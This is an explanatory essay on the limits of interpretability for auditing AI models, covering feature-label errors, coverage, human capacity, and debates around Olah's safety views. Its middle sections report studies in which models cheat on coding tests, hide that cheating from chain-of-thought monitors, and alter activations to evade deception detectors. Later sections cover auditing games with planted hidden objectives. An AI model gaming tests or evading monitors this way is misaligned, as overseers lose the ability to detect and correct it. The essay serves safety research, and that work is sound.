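Some newer tools describe activations in words, and they also have faithfulness problems. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained models to use a secret word internally, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it. They then trained oracles on these models' activations, and each oracle developed a blind spot for its own model's secret word. If such a tool doesn't mention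 a concept, an auditor can't conclude that the concept is absent.

### Coverage and the 250 wrong labels

Suppose an auditor has labels for 5,000 features, slightly fewer than the number of channels in InceptionV1's main blocks, and 95% of the labels are right. That would be an excellent result by current standards, but about 250 labels would be wrong, and no one would know which. Checking 100 labels at random would find about five errors and leave about 245 in the rest of the list. To have a 95% chance that all 5,000 labels are right, the auditor would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

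Features also act together. The list contains about 12.5 million pairs, and about 1.2 million of them include at least one wrong label.

How much the labeling errors matter depends on which features are mislabeled. Suppose that, before the examination, there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous fault. Suppose also that the fault would involve a single feature, and that the auditor would recognize it whenever that feature's label is right. The auditor examines all 5,000 features and finds no fault.

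| How often the label of a harmful feature is wrong | Chance of a fault after a clean examination |
|---|---|
| 5%, as for other features | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

If labeling errors are random, a clean examination is strong evidence that the model is safe. But there are reasons to expect labels for harmful features to be worse than average. A harmful feature may be active only in rare circumstances, which leaves few examples to label it from. In the last row, every harmful feature has a misleading label, so the examination provides no information about safety. Training could produce something close to this if it rewarded the model for looking harmless.

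Finding a fault requires much less than showing that a model has none. Suppose another auditor has time for only 250 features, chosen at random, and a fault involves 20 of the 5,000. The auditor would have about a 62% chance of seeing at least one of those 20 with a correct label. Once a test confirms the fault, wrong labels on other features don't change that result.

The illustration assumes a favourable case, in which every feature is on the list. No current method can guarantee that, and nobody yet has a convincing answer to the problem. The 2018 article acknowledged that its methods could "show only specific aspects" of a model's behaviour, and called for techniques with broader coverage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes testing interpretability methods on five dimensions together, including completeness, because the field still lacks a standard evaluation.

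### How much people can take in

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that a person would need hours to understand the many channels that each slightly affect the output, even for one photograph. Grouping the channels reduces this work but loses detail.

An auditor who spent two minutes reading and labeling each feature would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, for 5,000 features. At the same rate, the 34 million latents that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 570 working years. Another model can write the labels, which saves the reading time, but then the auditor has to trust that model's labels.

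*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the more general objection that faithful explanations of systems grow more complex as the systems do, until the explanations are useless to people. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* is more hopeful, and compares a full description of a network to a huge piece of software, such as the Linux kernel, that people could still understand. The comparison supports some optimism, since many programmers can share the work and no one has to hold all of it in mind. But programmers still find security flaws in the Linux kernel after decades of reading it, so a readable description would not prove that a network is safe.

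An interface that shows only some of a model's channels can also mislead, even when everything it shows is true. Suppose it shows the five channels that contributed most to the answer "Labrador retriever", each adding 2 to the score, and leaves out 500 others that each added 0.03. A user may wrongly conclude that the five explain the answer, although they added 10 in total and the hidden channels added 15.

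The 2018 trust section set a standard that applies here. It suggested that a key sign of a trustworthy interface would be that the information it displays does not lead users to wrong conclusions about the model, including conclusions the interface never states. The section acknowledged that the paper's own interfaces had room to improve in this respect.

Whether an interface meets this standard depends on what people infer from it, so researchers have to test it on people. Leavitt and Morcos cite two such studies of saliency maps. In one, the maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images. In the other, they helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output for new images. The results for feature visualizations were somewhat better, but people still made many errors, even though they only had to compare two images for one channel. An auditor has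 the harder task of predicting the behaviour of a whole model.

### Training a model on how it decides

The 2018 article also proposed using interpretability during training. People can already train a model by rating its outputs, but some problems are hard to see in outputs alone. Discrimination may be spread so thinly through a model's decisions that no single one looks wrong. The way a model makes decisions may also have harmful consequences that never occur in the training tasks. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggested that people could use interpretability interfaces to give feedback on the decision process as well, so that models learn to make the right decisions "for the right reasons".

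One network's picture of a dumbbell came with an arm attached. A trainer could reward that network for recognizing dumbbells and penalize it whenever an arm detector contributed to the answer. This is technically feasible because nearly all the techniques in the article are differentiable, so training can use gradients to adjust the weights in response to what an interface shows.

The article warns that "if we aren't careful, this may lead to the model fooling us". This could happen even if the model has nothing like an intention. The penalty in the dumbbell example falls when the network stops relying on arms, but it also falls when the network detects arms through neurons that the interface doesn't label as arm detectors. The gradient doesn't distinguish between the two solutions. If 250 of 5,000 labels are wrong, an arm detector might go unnoticed in many places.

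The researchers wrote that training with such feedback puts interpretability techniques "in the middle of an adversarial setting". A method that works on a model trained without it may fail on a model that was rewarded during training for doing well on that method.

### Evidence on the risk up to 2026

Some of the clearest evidence comes from text instead of activations. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In experiments reported in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a second model checked the chains of thought of a model in training for signs of cheating on programming tasks, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. It caught far more cheating than a monitor that had access to only the model's actions.

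The researchers then gave the model a lower reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less often and solved more tasks honestly, but its reasoning no longer revealed the remaining cheating, and the monitor missed almost all of it. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong pressure of this kind to chains of thought.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model's reasoning could come to look harmless when it wasn't, even when training rewarded only the final output and put no direct pressure on the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write its reasoning the same way. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both.

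Researchers have run similar experiments with activations, which are closer to the 2018 proposal. *The Obfuscation Atlas* describes models trained on programming tasks where they could cheat by writing the expected test results into the code. A detector looked for deception in their activations. Some models remained honest. In others, the activations changed so that the detector no longer responded to deceptive text. A third group wrote deceptive text that got past the detector, typically by including a justification for the cheat.

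The activations changed as training continued, with or without a penalty from the detector, so an auditor can't assume that a detector still works just because nobody trained against it. The penalty encouraged only the justifications. Training could produce honest models when the researchers combined a large enough penalty with a strong enough constraint that kept the model close to its starting point.

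Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections to provide a reward for training. The scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could influence its score only through the text it wrote.

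The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. After training, the scoring probes worked as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues concluded that in this case learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but thought it plausible that further training would change that.

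These results suggest that the outcome depends on which solution is easier for training to reach. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* similarly argues that a detector has to be very robust if a model can do well only by defeating it, but that a weaker one may suffice when a harmless alternative is available. The post expresses more concern about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, because this could leave a model whose activations no probe can read.

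Goodfire suggests training a model with some interpretability tools and auditing it with others, which could keep the audit independent. This would help if the other tools still worked on a model when one failed. Researchers don't yet know how often they would, and two tools that analyze the same activations may fail together.

Another idea is to keep the reward from changing the part of the system that the tool reads. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* proposes a design in which the reward shapes only a system's goals. Its beliefs, which the tool reads, are learned separately. Current language models don't separate goals from beliefs in this way. Even with this separation, according to the post, the reward could reinforce a deceptive plan that the tool happened to miss.

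Developers can also break the fifth premise by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports similar accidents in several released models, despite the company's policy against grading the chain of thought. OpenAI found no clear loss in monitors' ability to read the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

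Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how grading a model's reasoning during training might change that reasoning without the change being measured. If the grader penalized the model only when its reasoning mentioned misaligned goals, this might affect about one training run-through in 6,700. The model could learn to leave out those goals without otherwise changing its reasoning, so a general readability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff considered this unlikely.

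The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends monitoring as one layer of defence among several. It also asks developers to avoid, all else equal, training chains of thought to "look nice". This norm makes the fifth premise more likely to hold, but the accidents show that an auditor also needs evidence that the developer followed it.

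### What each conclusion requires

| Conclusion | Stable meanings, faithfully reported | Coverage | What people must take in | No reward for looking good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | For every feature | Complete | The whole result | Required |
| Reliable detection of faults | For features such faults involve, with a known error rate | Everywhere such faults could occur | Every warning | Required, unless tests show that detection survives it |
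| Discovery of some faults | For one feature, well enough to suggest a test | Any part | One finding | Not required |
| Better scientific understanding | For the parts under study | Any part | The parts under study | Not required |

Proving that a model is safe also requires deciding which of its computations are dangerous, a step the five premises leave out. Even a complete and correct account of the model describes only what it computes. Whether a computation is dangerous depends on where the model runs and what it controls. Confusing a baseball with a shark's mouth is harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but might not be in one that warns swimmers about sharks.

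Reliable detection is more realistic because researchers can measure it. They can plant a known fault in a set of test models, called model organisms, and count how often a method finds it. Even if a method finds the fault in all of 60 test models, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that real faults resemble the planted ones.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives reason to doubt this assumption. The study trained 61 test models and examined them with four interpretability techniques. The compared models showed the same unusual behaviour equally often, but had been trained to do so in different ways. How well the techniques worked depended strongly on the training method and on how the training data was generated. Mixing the behaviour into a more realistic training process tended to make it harder to find. Detection rates measured on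 artificial test models may therefore overestimate how often the techniques would find faults that arise in ordinary training.

A tool can also perform only modestly in tests of the task it was built for. In one test, Prasad and colleagues used probes to flag false claims. About 85% of the flagged claims were false, but the probes caught only 56% of the false claims. Such a tool can find many errors, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a particular claim is true.

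Simple methods may be better at finding a model's faults than trying to understand it fully. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes work on models that behave differently when they detect a test. Attempts at near-complete understanding had not helped, but taking the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts worked. The resulting direction did not have to be one of the network's own basic units, because the researchers could check its usefulness by its effects.

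Scientific understanding can tolerate many mistakes because later experiments can correct them, as happened with the first interpretation of the fur detector in mixed4a. The value of this understanding for safety is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the assumption that mechanistic understanding directly implies safer systems "largely untested". It also asks whether methods that never look inside a model could detect deception or dangerous capabilities just as well.

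## How researchers weighed the limits against the hope of auditing models

The researchers who reported the limits of feature visualization also wrote about how the work might help AI safety. The strength of their claims varied by year and by type of document.

### From no safety claim to "increased optimism"

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert presented the method as a way to understand networks, but wrote that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. They made no claim about safety. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* discussed both the hope for human oversight and the reasons to distrust its interfaces.

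In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that seeing how a network assembles a class such as "fireboat" from parts can "help us build confidence in our models" and reveal where a model isn't doing what people want. But they thought that truly understanding why a network behaves as it does would require fully understanding its hidden layers. They considered atlases inadequate for improving models, partly because nobody can learn much by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks. An auditor who wants to know what changed between two versions of a model has the same problem.

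Distill lists two anonymous reviewers for the atlas article and a third, David Bau, who had led the Network Dissection study. Carter and colleagues credited the reviewers with significantly improving the paper, which ends with a long section on its technical limits.

OpenAI left those limits out of its announcement. It described the project as safety-relevant research, wrote that atlases had worked better than expected, and reported "increased optimism" that people could achieve interpretability "in a strong sense" for vision models. Olah and Schubert wrote the announcement and also co-wrote the article, so the difference in tone doesn't reflect a disagreement between two groups.

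The announcement reported that noodles pasted into the corner of a picture of a frying pan fooled the network 45% of the time, and that some other patches worked as often as 93% of the time. Olah and Schubert compared the network's reliance on noodles to the errors behind unfair or biased models. The evidence in the announcement supports the claim that people can use an atlas to find faults in a network, but it is little evidence about whether anyone could understand a whole vision model.

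### Olah's case for safety, as Hubinger told it

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published the fullest statement of the safety argument, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, on 1 November 2019. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Olah then led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team. Hubinger wrote the post after many exchanges with Olah, but stressed that it gave his own interpretation and not necessarily Olah's views. In a comment, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He added that many of the ideas came from a wider group of researchers around Distill, some of whom would disagree about safety.

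Hubinger listed four benefits in Olah's order of importance. The first was auditing before deployment. Developers could examine a finished model with every tool they had, and if it had learned something dangerous, they could throw it away and try again, which Hubinger called a "mulligan". This depended on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools. Hubinger also thought developers should ideally audit throughout the development of more capable systems, to find problems early.

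The second was deliberate design, in which researchers who understood why their models worked could use that knowledge to improve them instead of relying on trial and error. Olah also expected a change in what people find worrying. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after seeing a proper structural analysis, that person would notice when an analysis was missing.

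An example Olah gave in the comments shows how far researchers were from using such findings to design better models. In InceptionV1, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests that a designer who wanted better curvature detection could add neurons there. But other researchers had gotten much better results by adding layers and trying a dozen other changes more or less at random.

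The third benefit was feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, which the 2018 article had proposed. Hubinger compared it to asking students to show their work, and repeated the warning that a model might learn only to look transparent. The Clarity team was also working on "model diffing", a systematic way to compare the concepts in two models. This could track how a model changes during training, which atlases could not do.

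The last was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a model to predict data and then read off what it had learned about the world. People would decide how to use that knowledge. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI agents that act directly.

Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later for the forum's retrospective on 2019 and proposed the game of go as a test of this idea. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had learned a great deal from the programs' moves and win estimates, but Filan knew of no one who had learned anything new about go by looking inside the networks.

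### The auditing game

Clarity wanted methods that would reliably catch a problem and would not have to "get lucky", as Hubinger's post puts it. One way the team measured its progress was a game for two researchers:

1. The first researcher takes a trained network and changes it, for example so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles.
2. The second researcher receives the changed network but no description of the change.
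3. The second researcher studies it using only interpretability tools, without looking at the images it gets wrong.
4. The second researcher has to work out exactly what the first one changed.

The ban on looking at errors makes sense because a dangerous fault may occur only on inputs that nobody has tried. Stephen Casper said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that a network can pass its test set and still behave dangerously on very unusual inputs. For example, someone may have planted a Trojan, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Casper thought interpretability tools could, at least in theory, find such faults.

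The fault in the rifle example would be hard to find with pictures of single neurons. The dog and cat detectors might look normal, because the fault is in how a later layer combines them.

The game Hubinger described also doesn't measure how often auditors report faults that aren't there, only how often they find real ones, because every network in it contains a fault. If ten of 1,000 real models had a serious hidden fault, and an auditor flagged 90% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones, the auditor would flag nine faulty models and 99 sound ones, so only about one warning in twelve would be correct.

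In his review, Filan asked how much success the auditors had had since the post. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues publicly answered a version of that question for a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because its training documents had described reward models as favouring chocolate. Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model through its ordinary interface, failed.

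The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. Their success shows the value of access to a model and its data, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. With only three attempts, all successful, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. All the teams also examined the same model with the same fault.

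Later in 2025, Anthropic, the AI company that had run the experiment, gave the same model to an AI agent equipped with auditing tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single investigations. When a second program combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Unlike a human team, an automated auditor can easily repeat its work many times, but even with combined findings it missed the objective more than half the time.

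*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the models' outputs, especially those in which another model wrote varied prompts. Some tools that had done well in separate tests didn't help the agent. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into a model, which agrees with what *The Model Organism Lottery* found the same year.

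These experiments support part of the 2019 hope for auditing. Auditors can find a planted objective that a model doesn't disclose, sometimes by examining the model's internals. But none of the results comes close to the reliability that Clarity was aiming for, and the planted objectives did not require a model to evade the auditors' tools.

### What "faithful" meant

Olah believed that very strong interpretability was possible, which Hubinger described as one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety. Olah imagined a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code people could read. The code might be enormous, but it would be faithful to the network, whereas much other interpretability research aimed only to approximate what a network does in particular cases. Olah thought people could produce such code if they were willing to put in the effort,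 even if that meant inspecting every neuron.

Wei Dai, commenting on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, asked what it meant for readable code to be "faithful" to a network. Dai didn't see how the code could give exactly the same outputs, because networks compute with continuous quantities and readable code is discrete. Dai also wasn't sure how it could work if the code only had to capture the important elements, and suggested starting with a toy network of about 100 neurons.

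Gabriel Goh, a member of Clarity, replied without claiming to speak for Olah. Goh wrote that exact agreement is nearly impossible because computers round numbers in slightly different ways. The working standard was that the readable version could replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". Researchers could round weights or remove those that made no difference, but they were not interested in mere approximations. Goh added that people can understand numerical algorithms as well as discrete code, and that the team was already making progress on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

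Goh's standard is a demanding scientific test but a weak safety test. Suppose one image in a million triggers a dangerous response. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so there is about a 95% chance that none of them triggers it. The readable version could leave out the dangerous response and still match the network's measured accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had already shown that removing a unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing the average.

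Researchers have since built partial replacements for language models, but the activity that sparse autoencoders miss keeps them from meeting Goh's standard.

### Do stronger models have clearer concepts?

Olah's optimism also rested on a guess about scale, which *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* presents as a graph of interpretability against a model's strength. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Even stronger models can express the real concepts, so they become clearer, up to roughly human level. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people. Hubinger suggested that this decline might disappear if the person interpreting the model had help from AI.

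Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, similarly expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they became more powerful, because they would use features that people also tend to use (Bergal, 2019, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*). His overall optimism rested mainly on other grounds. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, gives an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from researchers focused on the long-term future.

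Two networks are weak evidence for a trend. AlexNet and InceptionV1 differ in design as well as strength, and Bau and colleagues had already shown that a change in training can make neurons much harder to interpret without reducing accuracy. InceptionV1 also contains unit 55, which responds to both cats and cars, so the extra capacity had not eliminated polysemantic neurons.

Filan's deeper objection in the review was that people may be unable to recover a network's concepts even if those concepts are easy to understand. Human brains contain human concepts, yet neuroscientists find it hard to read them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan also thought it was a bad sign that a search with few constraints produces bizarre images, since this suggests that people don't really know what the neurons represent.

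Some later evidence seemed to favour Olah. In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he described neurons in CLIP. The early layers looked much like those of other vision models, but near the output the team found neurons far more abstract than any they had seen before. One responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to alarm clocks, early times of day and pictures of pancakes, and the team took it to represent morning. People can name what connects the things each neuron responds to. But CLIP had learned from captions, which often mention such ideas, so its training data may explain these neurons better than its strength does.

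Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger models and datasets make vision models easier to interpret in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses from people who predicted which images would activate a unit, as in the earlier studies of InceptionV1. Across nine models, interpretability did not improve with the size of the model or of its training dataset. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent ones seemed harder.

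The 2026 comparison by Dravid and colleagues had more mixed results. Only the Rosetta neurons became clearer in larger models, and anyone examining a larger model neuron by neuron would find a smaller proportion of them.

The conjecture has done badly as a prediction about single neurons, but it may still be right about concepts, because a network could have very clear concepts and spread each of them over many neurons. Nobody can test that version properly without a reliable way of finding the concepts.

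### Doubts about proof, deception and security

In October 2019, shortly before Hubinger's post, AI safety researchers argued online about interpretability. One complained that colleagues were optimistic by default and hadn't thought it through. Another conceded that interpretability was unlikely to satisfy anyone who wanted proof that an AGI was safe, or who expected AI to improve in a sudden jump, but argued that if progress was gradual, ordinary engineering practice should work reasonably well, and that looking inside a system was an obvious part of that practice. This argument also depended on the first failure not being fatal, because ordinary engineering makes systems highly reliable but not perfect.

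The sceptic agreed it was reasonable to hope that interpretability would help people notice when something was wrong, but had been objecting to claims that it could solve alignment. Having people read a decompiled network and give feedback on it throughout training seemed impractically expensive, and competition might lead companies to deploy systems anyway. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Dai similarly complained that giving feedback on a model's process amounts to programming by nudging, which seemed very inefficient.

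A third participant in the October exchange argued that an auditor's account of a network can be wrong a small percentage of the time without being dangerous, because by default the network isn't exploiting the errors. Engineers likewise leave quantum mechanics out of their calculations for bridges, and no bridge exploits the omission. The participant later acknowledged that in some circumstances a model might work against the people inspecting it, and that simple use of transparency tools could then fail.

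Hubinger's proviso about deception covers those circumstances. One critic argued that a deceptive model would adapt to whatever tools people used, so only a checker about as intelligent as the model could catch it. Hubinger agreed that there would be little hope of catching a model already plotting to fool the tools. The plan was to use the tools during training to keep the model from reaching that state. If deception develops gradually, preventing it could be much easier than detecting it in an arbitrary finished model.

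Hubinger's reply implies that auditors would have to do more than inspect a model just before deployment, because by then the model might already be able to evade inspection. But using the tools to guide training brings back the risk that the model learns to evade them. Later experiments confirmed this risk for some detectors, though not in every case.

Ben Pace doubted that making a system more transparent improves its security to the same degree. A codebase that wasn't designed to be secure is typically very hard to secure, and a readable version of a neural network would be such a codebase. Pace asked whether anyone at Clarity could explain how dangerous optimization enters a system, and how transparency would let people find and remove it.

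Pace also compared people's views on whether the problem could be solved at all. Olah had made progress and saw no reason in principle why it should stop, while another researcher had tried, made little progress and concluded the opposite. Olah accepted this description. Critics usually replied that the next kind of model would be different because it would be larger, use language or learn to plan. Olah found the concern reasonable, but pointed out that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models. The first three years or so of Olah's own work had included many dead ends, such as visualizing very small networks. Olah also reported being "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism."

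### Higher and lower aims

In a 2021 interview, Olah described the hope for safety as a series of fallbacks. The best outcome would be to understand a powerful system completely and be confident that nothing unsafe was happening inside it. If that proved too hard, researchers might understand one part of it well enough to tell, for example, whether the model was being manipulative at that moment. Failing that, they might catch problems with some probability, without claiming to catch every problem of any given kind. Catching some problems in weaker systems could also help society judge how risky stronger ones would be.

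Olah described scale as the main weakness of the approach. The largest circuit that researchers had understood in detail had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. Olah suggested several ways to close the gap. Recurring patterns sometimes simplify a network by a factor of ten. Society might pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough. Researchers might also find larger structures in a network, just as biologists study tissues as well as cells, and answer some safety questions at that level.

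Anthropic, which Olah left OpenAI to help start, is still ambitious about interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is much more ambitious than catching some faults with an unknown probability, though meeting the goal would not prove that a model has no faults. The auditing experiments published so far have not met it.

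A common argument for auditing a model's internals is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could imitate a safe one in everything it writes, so only its internals could reveal the deception. Some people who once accepted this argument no longer do, because present methods are noisy and a model might hide its intentions from them as well.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post, went further and disputed most of the 20 ways that another researcher had listed in which interpretability might reduce risk. It argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when countering deceptive models. The results from *AuditBench* fit the general claim fairly well, since the agent did best without looking inside the models. They don't settle the question for deceptive models, because a model that recognizes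 a test could give harmless answers to any number of prompts.

Other researchers have kept working on model internals but lowered their aims. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, for example, gives up on near-complete understanding in favour of solving specific problems. Work on lie detection has a similarly limited goal. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, addresses the danger that a model will become deceptive, pass its safety evaluation by lying, and then do harm once in use, for instance by corrupting the training data of future models. A detector that reads the model's activations could catch many of the lies it tells during evaluation.

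FAR.AI also describes a more ambitious, still unproven version. The evaluator would ask the model whether it had answered everything as the user would expect if the user had full information. The evaluator would then supply the answer "yes" in place of the model's own reply and check whether the detector registers it as a lie. If this worked, a model could not avoid detection just by refusing to answer or choosing its words carefully. It is not yet known whether such detectors are practical.

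### Did the researchers take the limits seriously enough?

The researchers arguably weighed the limits fairly. They published evidence against their own method in the same articles as the pictures. In 2018 they warned that models might learn to fool the interfaces, years before anyone demonstrated something similar in a large language model. In Hubinger's account, the proviso about deception is attached to the first benefit. In 2019, at least one defender of interpretability readily gave up the claim that it could provide proof.

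The researchers were less careful about how far their evidence reached. OpenAI's announcement based its optimism about understanding vision models in a strong sense on a handful of successful patches. The conjecture about scale was based on a comparison of two networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents inspecting every neuron as a possible route to full understanding and never mentions polysemantic neurons, although Olah had written two years earlier that neurons might not be the right units to study. The early articles relied on the judgement of researchers who had spent years looking at feature visualizations. When Borowski and colleagues tested the visualizations on other people in 2020, ordinary photographs worked better.

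The record since then best fits a third reading, that the researchers saw most of the limits as problems they could solve. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues already hoped to get rid of polysemantic neurons, and Olah later worked on *Toy Models of Superposition* and much of the research on sparse autoencoders. This attitude led to better tools than pictures of single neurons. It also carried a risk for auditors, because people may start to treat a problem as minor when researchers expect to solve it but haven't yet. Seven years after Hubinger's post, auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective that a colleague planted in a model, but they can't yet reliably estimate how often they would miss one that arose unintentionally.
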